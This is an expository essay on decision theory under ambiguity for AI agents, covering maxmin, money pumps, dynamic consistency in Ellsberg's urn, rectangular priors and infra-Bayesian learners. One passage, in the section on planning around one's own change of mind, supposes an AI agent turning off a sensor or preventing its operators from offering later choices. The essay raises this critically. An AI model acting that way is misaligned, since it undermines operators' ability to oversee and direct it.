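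Suppose two networks both predict a reward of 0.5 for a familiar arm, and predict 0.6 and 1.0 for an arm with no data. If the agent scores each arm by its mean prediction minus twice the standard deviation, the new arm scores 0.4 and the agent keeps to the familiar one. In this case, the agent rejects the new arm because the networks disagree about how good it is, even though both rate it higher than the familiar arm.

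Investors have known a version of this problem for decades, because a standard method ranks portfolios by the mean and variance of their returns. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) recounts the Norwegian insurance theorist Borch's famous argument that no rational investor's preferences could depend on the mean and standard deviation alone. With four equally likely states, for example, payoffs of (1, 2, 3, 4) have a mean minus variance of 1.25, but raising the last payoff to 5 lowers this to about 0.56.

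For a score of the form $m - s^2/(2\lambda)$, a small improvement under one model raises the score only if that model's payoff is less than $\lambda$ above the average, so no single $\lambda$ is safe at every scale of reward. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) keeps this formula where improvements raise the score and elsewhere uses the closest rule that never penalises an improvement. The exponential formula behind multiplier preferences also avoids the problem, because it rises with every model's payoff.

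### The complete class theorem

No Bayesian would choose a strictly dominated option. A theorem Wald published in 1947, and a related lemma David Pearce proved for games in 1984, provide a converse. With finitely many models and options, an option that isn't best under any prior is strictly dominated, possibly by a random choice among the others.

With two models, we can see why by plotting each option as a point, with its payoff under model 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff under model 2 on the vertical axis. Randomising between options fills in the area between the points. If nothing in that area is both higher and further right than the chosen point, we can draw a straight line through the point that leaves the whole area on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights of the two models, and the chosen option has the highest expected utility under those weights.

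Greinecker and Kuzmics give an example based on Howard Raiffa's reply to Ellsberg. One urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. The agent can bet on white from the known urn, or on either colour from the unknown one. A maxmin agent that doesn't randomise may choose the known urn, with its 49 per cent chance of winning. No Bayesian would, because a Bayesian must assign at least one colour in the unknown urn a probability of 50 per cent or more. Neither bet on the unknown urn dominates the bet on the known one, but tossing a coin to pick the colour gives a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the unknown urn contains.

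An agent that judges random choices as a whole gains nothing by departing from what some Bayesian would do. Kuzmics (2017) concludes in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that even an agent using Wald's minimax rule chooses as if it maximised expected utility.

This is a weak argument against pessimism, though people often make it. The theorem doesn't specify a prior, so an agent can satisfy it with an absurdly pessimistic or absurdly hopeful one. It also doesn't require the agent to have a prior in mind, or to use the same one for different problems. When only one bet is offered, refusing A makes sense if the probability of $H$ is at least 0.6, and refusing B makes sense if it is at most 0.4. The theorem rules out refusing both bets only when the agent faces them together. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much of an agent's life counts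 as one decision.

Avoiding strict dominance is also a low standard, since even value-centric pessimism meets it.

### Money pumps

Exploitation arguments are meant to show that an agent loses out unless it maximises expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a version about advanced AI. In this version, an agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leads to a certain loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, the argument goes, and competent systems don't fall for such trades, so we should expect advanced systems to behave as if they maximise expected utility.

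An agent that applies minimax regret to one choice at a time can be money-pumped. The three options discussed earlier, which pay (30, 30, 0), (10, 40, 10) and (20, 20, 20), produce a cycle of pairwise choices. An agent that holds the first will pay 1 unit to swap it for the third, because swapping has a largest regret of 11 and keeping has one of 19. The largest regrets are the same for the next two swaps, so the agent will pay 1 unit to swap the third for the second, and another to swap the second for the first. It then holds the first option again but is 3 units poorer. An agent that compared whole plans would not make all three swaps, because doing nothing strictly dominates them.

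An agent that trades whenever its priors disagree can also end up with a worse option than the one it started with. If the probability of model 1 can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent might swap Familiar for Defer, and then Defer for a version of Familiar that is worth 1 unit less under both models. Bewley's inertia prevents this because the agent keeps what it has when its priors disagree. The agent could also refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up, but then its choices would depend on its past choices in the way Elga objects to.

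Bales finds the general argument fails because there is no known money pump against agents that violate the continuity axiom. The closest result concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of some outcome. That may be foolish, but it isn't a certain loss. The completeness axiom is also disputed. Bales suspects that a money pump works against incomplete preferences, while the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that there is none in the case of AI.

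Even if the argument succeeded, we would learn little about how cautious an AI agent will be, since an expected-utility maximiser can have any prior and any utility function. A money pump also harms an agent only if someone offers the trades and the agent considers them one at a time. Maxmin satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, so a pump against it would have to exploit its violation of independence. Such a pump usually offers one trade before the agent learns something and another afterwards, which works only if the new evidence makes the agent abandon its original plan.

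## Dynamic consistency: keeping to a plan as evidence arrives

An agent is dynamically consistent if, after each new observation, it still prefers to carry out the plan that was best at the start. This is always true of a Bayesian with one prior, but a maxmin agent that applies Bayes' rule to every prior in its set sometimes prefers a different plan after an observation. Anyone who knows when it will switch plans can charge it money for switching.

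### Ellsberg's urn with a hint

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ball and, before showing it, tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins a prize worth 1. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or on black, and a correct bet wins the same prize. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) discusses a problem of this kind as a hard case for its own theory.

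Before it hears the hint, the agent can plan to bet on black, which amounts to Ellsberg's bet on black or yellow, or plan to bet on red, which amounts to his bet on red or yellow. A maxmin agent that allows for every possible composition of the urn prefers the bet on black or yellow, so it plans to bet on black.

Now the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow. Let $x$ be the probability of black before the hint, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Under that prior, Bayes' rule gives

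$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3+x}, \qquad P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow}) = \frac{x}{1/3+x}.$$

The first ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2/3.

| Plan | Worst case before the hint | Worst case after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent drops its plan and bets on red, although it made the plan for exactly this situation. Before the hint, the yellow balls hedged the bet on black, because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones, but now that bet can win only if the ball is black.

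An agent that anticipates this would prefer not to hear the hint. The hint leads it to a bet whose worst-case chance of winning is 1/3, whereas without the hint it can bet on black and have a worst case of 2/3. It would therefore pay up to a third of the prize to avoid the hint. Randomising reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After "not yellow", the best random choice is a fair coin toss between red and black, which wins half the time under every prior. The agent still abandons the plan to bet on black, and would pay up to a sixth of the prize to avoid the hint.

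An agent that doesn't foresee its own change of preference is open to a money pump. Suppose it can't randomise and starts with the bet on red or yellow. It will pay 0.3 to swap this for the bet on black or yellow, because that raises its worst-case expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.37 after the payment. If the ball is yellow, both bets win and it has wasted 0.3. If the ball isn't yellow, it pays another 0.3 to swap black for red, so it ends up with its original bet and has lost 0.6.

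Smooth ambiguity has the same weakness. For example, an agent might apply a square root to each model's expected utility and consider two compositions equally likely, one with sixty black balls and one with sixty yellow. Before the hint, black scores 0.82 and red 0.79. After the hint "not yellow", the probability of the first composition rises to 3/4, and black scores 0.61 and red 0.68. Borgonovo and colleagues trace such reversals to the concavity of the function that makes the agent averse to ambiguity.

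### Why the yellow payoff matters

When a Bayesian compares the two plans, the chance of yellow cancels, so only the chances of black and red matter. Learning that the ball isn't yellow divides both chances by the same number, so the preference stays the same.

For an agent with Ellsberg's preferences, the payoff on yellow affects the choice between red and black, even though it is the same for both bets. Suppose the rules change so that a yellow ball wins nothing. The agent now plans to bet on red, whose worst-case chance of winning is 1/3, against 0 for black. Once the agent hears "not yellow", this game and the original offer the same two bets with the same evidence, but the agent made opposite plans for them. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, conclude that no agent can keep both plans if it considers only what can still happen.

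Decision theorists call that restriction consequentialism, in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory. It rules out choices that depend on past actions, missed payoffs or events that didn't occur. Galanis (2021) notes that allowing ambiguity-sensitive preferences generally requires relaxing either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. The alternative is to restrict the set of priors so that the two can't conflict, which in the urn example means giving up Ellsberg's preferences.

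### Evidence that widens the range

The hint widened the probability of red from exactly 1/3 to a range from 1/3 to 1, but only one of the two possible answers had this effect. In dilation, a more extreme case, every possible answer widens the range. Suppose a hidden mechanism may link two fair coins in any way, so that they might always match or always differ. Before the toss, the second coin's probability of heads is 1/2. Once you see how the first coin landed, whether heads or tails, that probability becomes a range from 0 to 1.

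*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when this happens. One necessary condition is that the two events are dependent under at least one prior in the set. If the coins were independent under every prior, seeing the first would not change the probabilities for the second. A designer who knows that two quantities are unrelated should therefore include only priors under which they are independent.

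Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with a familiar result of Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a final decision. For a single prior $P$, possible observations $o$ and options $d$, the result is the inequality

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_d U(d\mid o) \;\ge\; \max_d \sum_o P(o)\,U(d\mid o).$$

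The left side is the value of choosing after the observation, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. The left can't be smaller because the agent could always ignore what it saw. This guarantee fails for a maxmin agent because it picks a new worst case after each observation, and those worst cases can contradict each other. Suppose the agent is offered a bet on heads for the second coin. If the first coin lands heads, its worst case is that the coins always differ, and if the first lands tails, its worst case is that they always match. It refuses to pay 0.45 for the bet in either event, though it would have paid that before seeing the first coin.

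A maxmin agent can even act against a signal that it considers reliable. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, gives an example that works as follows with convenient numbers. A price will go up or down, and a forecaster will predict which. The agent's set consists of two priors and their averages:

| Forecast, outcome | Prior 1 | Prior 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 0.90 | 0 |
| Up, down | 0.05 | 0.05 |
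| Down, up | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Down, down | 0 | 0.90 |

The forecast is right 90 per cent of the time under both priors, so an agent that commits itself in advance will follow it. But if the agent waits and hears "up", betting on a rise has a worst-case chance of winning of 0, because under prior 2 the forecaster predicts a rise only when the price is about to fall. Betting on a fall has a worst-case chance of about 0.05, under prior 1. The agent therefore bets against the forecast, whether it is "up" or "down", and wins only 10 per cent of the time, though this is still better than the 5 per cent it could guarantee with no forecast. If it can toss a coin, it wins half the time with or without the forecast, so the forecast is worthless to it.

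### Rules chosen before and after seeing the data

Statisticians face the same problem with Γ-minimax. They can choose a complete decision rule before the data arrive, picking the one with the best worst-case expected result over the class of priors. Or they can wait for the data, update every prior, and choose an action by the same criterion over the updated class. The two methods agree when the class contains only one prior.

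*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a simple case where updating changes which choice has the best worst case. Suppose a doctor knows that two thirds of patients have illness A and the rest have illness B. The doctor can see whether a patient has a rash, but knows nothing about how the rash relates to either illness. The plan with the best worst case, chosen before seeing the patient, is to diagnose A every time, which is wrong for one patient in three. If the doctor sees the patient and updates every prior, the probability of A could be anything from 0 to 1, whether or not there is a rash. Tossing a coin now has the best worst case. But under every prior in the class, the coin is wrong for half of patients, so as a plan it is strictly dominated by always diagnosing A.

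Part of the trouble is that updating every prior takes no account of how well each one predicted the evidence. In another of their examples, there are two priors about a signal and an outcome, each of which is 0 or 1. With a 10 per cent error rate, they come to this:

| | Signal is 0 | Outcome is 1, if signal is 0 | Outcome is 1, if signal is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Prior 2 | 10% | 10% | 90% |

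Always predicting 1 is wrong only 18 per cent of the time under either prior. But if the signal is 0, an agent that updates both priors does not discount prior 2, even though the signal had only a 10 per cent chance under that prior. The agent then thinks the chance that the outcome is 1 could be either 10 or 90 per cent, so it tosses a coin to choose its prediction.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the gap by imagining an opponent who picks the prior. If the opponent must pick before anyone sees the data, the rule chosen in advance is optimal and remains so afterwards. If the opponent can see the data first, updating every prior is optimal. On this reading there is no inconsistency, only two different games. (In the first game, the best rule may be to update on everything, to ignore the data, or neither, as they show with a variation on the Monty Hall problem.)

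This is a good way to decide which method suits a real problem. The colors of the balls in Ellsberg's urn don't change after the hint, so the first game is the natural description and the agent should keep to black. The second game fits an agent whose surroundings can react to what it has just learned, such as a trader whose rivals see the same news.

### Agents that train once and agents that keep learning

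An offline learner that trains once and then runs a fixed policy can't abandon its plan, because it chooses its response to every situation during training and doesn't recalculate the worst case afterward.

The learner still has to choose between the two statistical methods once, when it turns its dataset into a set of models. The usual guarantees for offline learning apply to the whole procedure, limiting the loss in, say, 95 per cent of possible datasets, so a confidence region suits them better than updating every prior. In the example with the signal, a learner that discards any model at least nine times less likely than the best one would discard prior 2 after a signal of 0 and predict 1 as planned.

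The problem is more serious for an agent that keeps revising its models while it acts. For example, Cohen and Hutter's agent with a mentor revises its set of models at every step and then looks for a new worst-case policy. The rule doesn't require the new policy to be consistent with the one the agent preferred a step earlier. A company creates the same problem, more slowly, if it retrains a pessimistic policy every month on the policy's own logs. NEUBAY, which averages over its models, is consistent to the extent that its posterior is accurate.

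Even then, a reversal requires options or plans with different worst models, so designers should check for reversals where the agent hedges between models. In the three-option example, every option yields at least 45 under model 1 and at most 45 under model 2. A maxmin agent therefore chooses among both options and whole plans as a Bayesian would with the lowest admissible probability of model 1, and evidence about which model is true can't produce a reversal.

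### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider restore dynamic consistency by restricting the set of priors. They assume that the agent's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and some simpler conditions after every possible history, and that every observation is possible under every prior. They prove that such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule.

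A rectangular set contains every combination of its admissible one-step probabilities. The urn has two steps, the hint and the colour. The chance of "yellow" is between 0 and 2/3, and after "not yellow" the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1. In the original set these numbers move together, because an urn with many yellow balls has few black ones. The rectangular set also includes priors that combine a 2/3 chance of yellow, which implies no black balls, with a 1/3 chance of red after "not yellow", which implies sixty. Under that prior the chance of red is

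$$\Big(1-\tfrac23\Big)\times\tfrac13 = \tfrac19,$$

although the agent knows that exactly one ball in three is red. At the other end, combining no chance of yellow with certainty of red after "not yellow" makes red certain.

These extra priors make the agent consistent by changing its original plan. The worst case for black or yellow falls from 2/3 to 0, since red might be certain, while the worst case for red or yellow stays at 1/3. The agent now plans to bet on red and keeps to that plan, but it has given up the preference that made Ellsberg's example interesting. Epstein and Schneider use a narrower range of compositions, in which the lowest chance of red is 1/5, and also find that the agent prefers red or yellow to black or yellow. They accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this setting.

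They defend the larger set by distinguishing two things it might represent. One is the set of probability laws the agent considers possible, which needn't be rectangular. The other is the set that describes its preferences, which already includes the effects of reasoning backwards from later choices. This distinction answers the complaint that the agent believes something absurd about red balls, but not the complaint that it bets as if it believed it.

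The set also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the hint revealed whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is fixed at 1/3 and the chance of black after "not red" can be anything from 0 to 1. A designer therefore must know what the agent will observe, and when, before choosing its set of priors.

Rectangularity is much more natural when the uncertainty arises one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that moves up or down by one unit each period, where the chance of a rise lies in the same range every period. An agent facing this process has no reason to think that a low chance today rules out a high chance tomorrow. In the simplest version, the agent never learns, since the range stays the same after any number of observations. In more general versions, the range for the next step can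 depend on history.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find a condition, similar to Epstein and Schneider's, that determines when a smooth-ambiguity agent can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism.

### Planning with a robust Bellman equation

Engineers adopted the same condition for a computational reason. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for planning when the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process are uncertain. If each state $s$ and action $a$ has its own set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible probabilities, and the worst case can combine them freely, the best worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the next states:

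$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

A planner can solve this by repeated calculation, much as it would for a known environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes the problem as equivalent to a game in which one player picks actions and the other picks the probabilities.

Without the condition, a planner can't find the worst case one state at a time, because a choice of probabilities in one state restricts the choice in others. Finding the policy with the best worst case is then NP-hard in general.

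The easier calculation makes the planner more pessimistic. Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and an agent gets 1 unit for heads on odd tosses and 1 unit for tails on even tosses. Over 100 tosses it can expect exactly 50 units, because any bias lowers the expected reward on odd tosses by as much as it raises it on even ones, or the reverse. A planner with a rectangular set assumes that the chance of heads is 0.4 on odd tosses and 0.6 on even ones, so it expects only 40.

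Even so, some form of consistency is hard to avoid in step-by-step planning. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, considers agents whose preferences may depend on everything that has happened to them, and derives step-by-step evaluation from axioms that include dynamic consistency. He then merges histories that lead the agent to rank its future plans in the same way, so that the planner has less to store.

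### Keeping the plan, or planning around its failure

The most direct fix is to choose a plan at the start and carry it out, whatever the agent's updated preferences. In the urn example, the agent bets on black and keeps its guarantee of 2/3. A program can do this more easily than a person, since its designer can omit the step that reconsiders the plan. But the plan has to cover every observation in advance, which is rarely feasible in a large environment, and the agent will follow it even after discovering something the plan's author never considered.

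Hill (2020) argues that the standard formal statement of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better one, based on the contingencies the agent itself envisages, removes the conflict with ambiguity aversion. An agent that never expected to hear about yellow made no plan for that news, so it has no plan to break. This seems right for surprises, but it helps less when an AI agent's designer has listed its possible observations. The agent can then envisage all of them, and its set of priors still needs the right structure for those observations.

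An agent can also accept that it will change its mind, and choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. The economist Robert Strotz described this approach in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time, and Siniscalchi applies it to ambiguity. Suppose that, before the hint, the agent can trade the game for a safe contract that pays 1 if the ball is yellow and 0.5 if it isn't, so its worst case is 0.5. Committing to black would be better, at 2/3, but the agent knows that it will switch to red, which is worth only 1/3, so it takes the contract.

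Other authors had treated such behaviour as a game between a person's earlier and later selves. Siniscalchi shows that it follows from a single set of preferences, the agent's initial ranking of whole decision problems. Suppose an agent ranks the game higher when only the bet on black is available than when only the bet on red is, but no higher when both bets are available than when only red is. This ranking reveals that the agent expects to choose red. The approach works with any decision rule and any method of updating, and the agent always correctly anticipates its later choices.

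It loses some of what commitment would have gained, in this case a sixth of the prize. It also gives the agent a reason to interfere with its own future, for instance by having someone remove the option to bet on red. Siniscalchi treats refusing information as a similar rational trade-off, since information may make an agent worse off when the agent cannot commit to a plan. This is fairly harmless in a person, but an AI agent that reasoned this way might turn off a sensor or stop its operators from offering it a choice later, and the operators would have good reason to object.

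### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep Ellsberg's preferences and dynamic consistency, and give up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, selected according to the plan it made and the options it had.

In the urn where yellow wins, the agent planned to bet on black. One rule that keeps it to this plan discards every prior under which red is more likely than black and updates the rest. After "not yellow", the chance of black ranges from 1/2 to 2/3, so black remains the better bet. If yellow wins nothing, the agent planned to bet on red, so it keeps the priors under which red is at least as likely as black. The chance of red then ranges from 1/2 to 1. Among the rules that keep the agent to its plan, this one retains the most ambiguity. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a rule with this property always exists for maxmin preferences,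 provided that every prior gave the evidence a positive probability.

Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option to show that the agent can't use the same updated belief in both games, even one that makes red and black equally likely. Suppose the agent can also take 0.55 for certain if the ball isn't yellow. This doesn't change its original plan in either game. To keep both plans, it must later give black a probability of at least 0.55 in the first game and red a probability of at least 0.55 in the second, and no single belief does both.

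So two agents with the same priors and the same evidence end up with incompatible beliefs because they had different plans. Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge that such rules can rationalise earlier choices. This is a drawback if other people want to inspect or use the beliefs, but it matters less if people use the updated set only to make choices.

The consistency is also fairly limited. The rule ensures that the chosen plan remains at least as good as the feasible alternatives, but it doesn't preserve the ranking of the rejected plans. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule of their type can always do so. No such rule can always keep the chosen plan ahead of options that were never available, or prevent a strict preference from weakening into indifference.

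Borgonovo and colleagues take a similar approach to smooth ambiguity. Their agent plans consistently because it uses a single distorted prior throughout. Applied to the maxmin agent in the urn, the same idea would again select a prior that depends on the stakes. Black would be at least as likely as red when yellow wins, and red at least as likely as black when it doesn't.

### Carrying forward what didn't happen

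Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, changes what the agent stores. Each member of its set has a weight $m(s)$ for every outcome $s$, and a constant $c$. The weights needn't add up to 1. A member values an option with payoffs $f(s)$ at

$$\sum_s m(s)\,f(s) + c,$$

and the agent ranks options by their lowest value over the set. Initially the weights are ordinary priors and every constant is 0, so this is maxmin.

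Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the update. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent removes them from the sum but adds their expected contribution to the constant:

$$c \;\to\; c + \sum_{s\ \text{ruled out}} m(s)\,g(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the payoff the agent would have received in outcome $s$. It doesn't rescale each member separately, as Bayes' rule would. Instead it rescales the whole set at once, so that a certain 0 is still worth 0 and a certain 1 is still worth 1. This last step leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

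In the urn where yellow wins, each member starts with weights of 1/3 for red, $x$ for black and $2/3 - x$ for yellow. After "not yellow", the yellow weight moves into the constant, which becomes $2/3 - x$. The two bets are then worth

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{black:}\quad & x + \big(\tfrac23 - x\big) = \tfrac23,\\
\text{red:}\quad & \tfrac13 + \big(\tfrac23 - x\big) = 1 - x.
\end{aligned}
$$

Black is worth 2/3 under every member, and red's value falls to 1/3 when $x$ is 2/3, so the agent still bets on black. No rescaling is necessary here, because a certain 0 and a certain 1 already have the right values. If yellow wins nothing, the constant stays at 0, black's lowest value is 0, and the agent bets on red as planned.

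This works in general because the updated value of an option, before rescaling, is the original value of the plan that takes this option now and receives $g$ elsewhere. Updating therefore can't change how the agent ranks these plans. In effect, the agent commits to its initial plan but works it out one observation at a time. Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility results don't apply, because they cover rules that leave the agent with a set of ordinary priors, and here each member of the set also has a constant.

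A second benefit of leaving the weights alone is that a prior that gave the evidence a low probability has less influence on the choice, because it has little weight on the outcomes that remain. In the example with a signal and two priors, the lowest value after a signal of 0 is 0.82 for predicting 1 and 0.10 for predicting 0, so the agent predicts 1 instead of tossing a coin.

The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on payoffs in branches it knows didn't occur. It has to remember those payoffs and know what it would have done at any choice in those branches. The update also doesn't fix a badly chosen set of priors. In the three-option example with every $p$ admissible, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps deferring, just as a maxmin agent that updates every prior does.

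### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal and colleagues built the first working reinforcement learning agent of this kind. It handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. The update is linear, so it never creates new corners of the agent's set, and the agent needs to store only the corners. When the set has one member, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian, which they confirmed on four bandit problems.

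Their main experiment has two arms, one paying 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is all there is to learn. In a risky world the better arm is also a trap, which sometimes costs 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. Its rivals are Bayesians with a prior probability that the world is risky:

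| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Aryal and colleagues also tested Bayesian agents that use Thompson sampling, meaning they draw a model at random from the posterior and act as if it were true. This hardly helped when the prior was badly wrong, and the median regret in that case was 595.2.

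In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, without anyone having to supply that prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a median regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls. The runs seem to have lasted 100 rounds, so the agent almost never used the better arm.

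The Bayesian that fails has an extreme prior. The regrets in the risky worlds imply that each pull of the trap has about a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units, or 10 units on average. A Bayesian that knows which arm is better will avoid the trap whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent, since $0.7 - 10 \times 0.04 = 0.3$. A Bayesian with a prior of 5 or 10 per cent would be cautious too, simply because the loss is so large. The experiment shows how much damage a confident and mistaken prior can do, but a less confident prior would have prevented most of that damage.

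It also tests the worst-case attitude more than the update rule, because none of the rivals is a maxmin agent that updates every prior. A comparison with such an agent would show whether carrying forward the missing branches makes a practical difference. With a single state, the agent also has few opportunities to form a plan and then abandon it. Aryal and colleagues name multi-step problems as the next goal.

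In another experiment, an unknown process resets the arms' reward probabilities before every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and it doesn't switch even if arm 1 has been giving more reward. This is sensible if an adversary may be setting a trap, but wasteful if the probabilities are fixed. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also start with arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret in these experiments can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

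### How fast a worst-case agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy show that agents of this general type can do better than that in principle, if regret is suitably defined. In their framework, a model gives each action a convex set of possible outcome distributions. In every round, nature may pick any distribution from the set, depending on everything that has happened so far. For instance, a robot might predict precisely how the objects in a kitchen will behave but have only loose bounds on what the people will do.

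The agent doesn't know which model is true. Its regret after $T$ rounds compares its total reward with the best worst-case reward it could have guaranteed by knowing the true model:

$$T\,\max_a\,\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

Here $M(a)$ is the set of distributions that the true model $M$ allows for action $a$, and $r$ is the reward. This target is less demanding than the usual standard for adversarial problems, the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier proof that, under the usual standard, regret exponential in episode length can be unavoidable.

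For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, their bound on total regret over $T$ episodes is

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The previous bound was $H^2\,(S A\,T^2)^{1/3}$. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the new formula gives about 0.7 units of regret per episode and the old one about 3.7. In both cases the average falls towards zero as the agent gains experience, so worst-case planning is compatible with learning which limits nature obeys.

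The agent in this setting chooses a complete policy for each episode and revises its estimates between episodes, so it never has to reconsider a plan halfway through. The algorithm that achieves the bound isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows only with $\sqrt{T}$.

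## Which attitudes to ambiguity can be defended for an AI agent

An agent can keep Ellsberg's preferences and still carry out its plans if it lets payoffs it can no longer receive affect its choices, as infra-Bayesian agents do. Economists disagree about whether this is acceptable or shows that the preferences were a mistake. The strength of the arguments also changes when the agent is a machine that someone builds to act for other people.

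### The charge of irrationality

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue against the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational and that the degree of ambiguity aversion is a matter of taste. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is irrational if you would regret it after someone explained its consequences without giving you new information. People who get a probability puzzle wrong usually regret their answer once they see the correct one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's respondents should also regret their choices once they see what their preferences lead to over time.

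Their most striking example is about sunk costs. It uses the urn with a hint and a prize of 10 units, but yellow wins only if the agent pays a fee before the draw. As before, a maxmin agent that admits every composition plans to bet on red if yellow does not win and on black if it does. The first plan is worth 10/3 and the second 20/3 minus the fee, so the agent pays any fee below 10/3.

Suppose the agent carries out whatever it planned. If the fee is 3, it pays, learns that the ball is not yellow, and bets on black. If the fee is 4, it declines, learns that the ball is not yellow, and bets on red. The agent has the same two bets and the same information about the ball in both cases, but its choice depends on whether it has already paid the fee. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that economics teachers work hard to teach students not to reason this way.

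An agent that reconsiders after the hint avoids the sunk-cost problem but then abandons its plans or pays to avoid information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that sets of priors aren't beliefs in the sense economists need, because beliefs should change only in response to facts.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's results as a sensible habit applied in the wrong setting. In ordinary life, people who offer you a bet often know something you don't, so you have reason to avoid unclear odds. Subjects may carry this habit into a laboratory where nobody can manipulate the urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, in which 96 per cent of the subjects who correctly combined the probabilities in a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of those who didn't were averse to it.

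Halevy's result is good evidence that many people's ambiguity aversion comes from confusion, but a program can apply maxmin without arithmetical mistakes. The sunk-cost example is harder to answer. It assumes that only what can still happen should affect a choice, which a defender of planning rejects. On this view, the agent bets on black to complete a hedge, not to recover its 3 units, and it would lose the guarantee it paid for if it bet on red.

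*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) adds that the argument could be reversed: if ambiguity aversion is rational, then the difficulties over time are real and people may have to get used to them. This leaves the dispute largely unresolved. Al-Najjar and Weinstein do show that Ellsberg's preferences have a drawback in every version, so a designer who wants them has to decide which drawback to accept. They deliberately leave minimax regret and Bewley's incomplete preferences out of their critique.

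### Whether maxmin is even cautious

Some Bayesians object that maxmin is less cautious than it seems, because it assumes the worst about which model is true but then maximises expected utility within that model, however risky the option. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, Steady and Gamble. Steady yields 1 unit of utility under model 1 and 10 under model 2. Under either model, Gamble has a 99 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units and a 1 per cent chance of winning 99,200, so its expected utility is 2. A maxmin agent takes Gamble, because its worst-case expected utility is 2 and Steady's is 1. A neutral agent that gives the models equal weight takes Steady, which is worth 5.5 on average.

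The defence is that these numbers are utilities, so they already include any dislike of large losses. That is correct, but it means that ordinary caution belongs in the utility function, which is much of the Bayesian's case. Maxmin then serves only to handle unknown probabilities.

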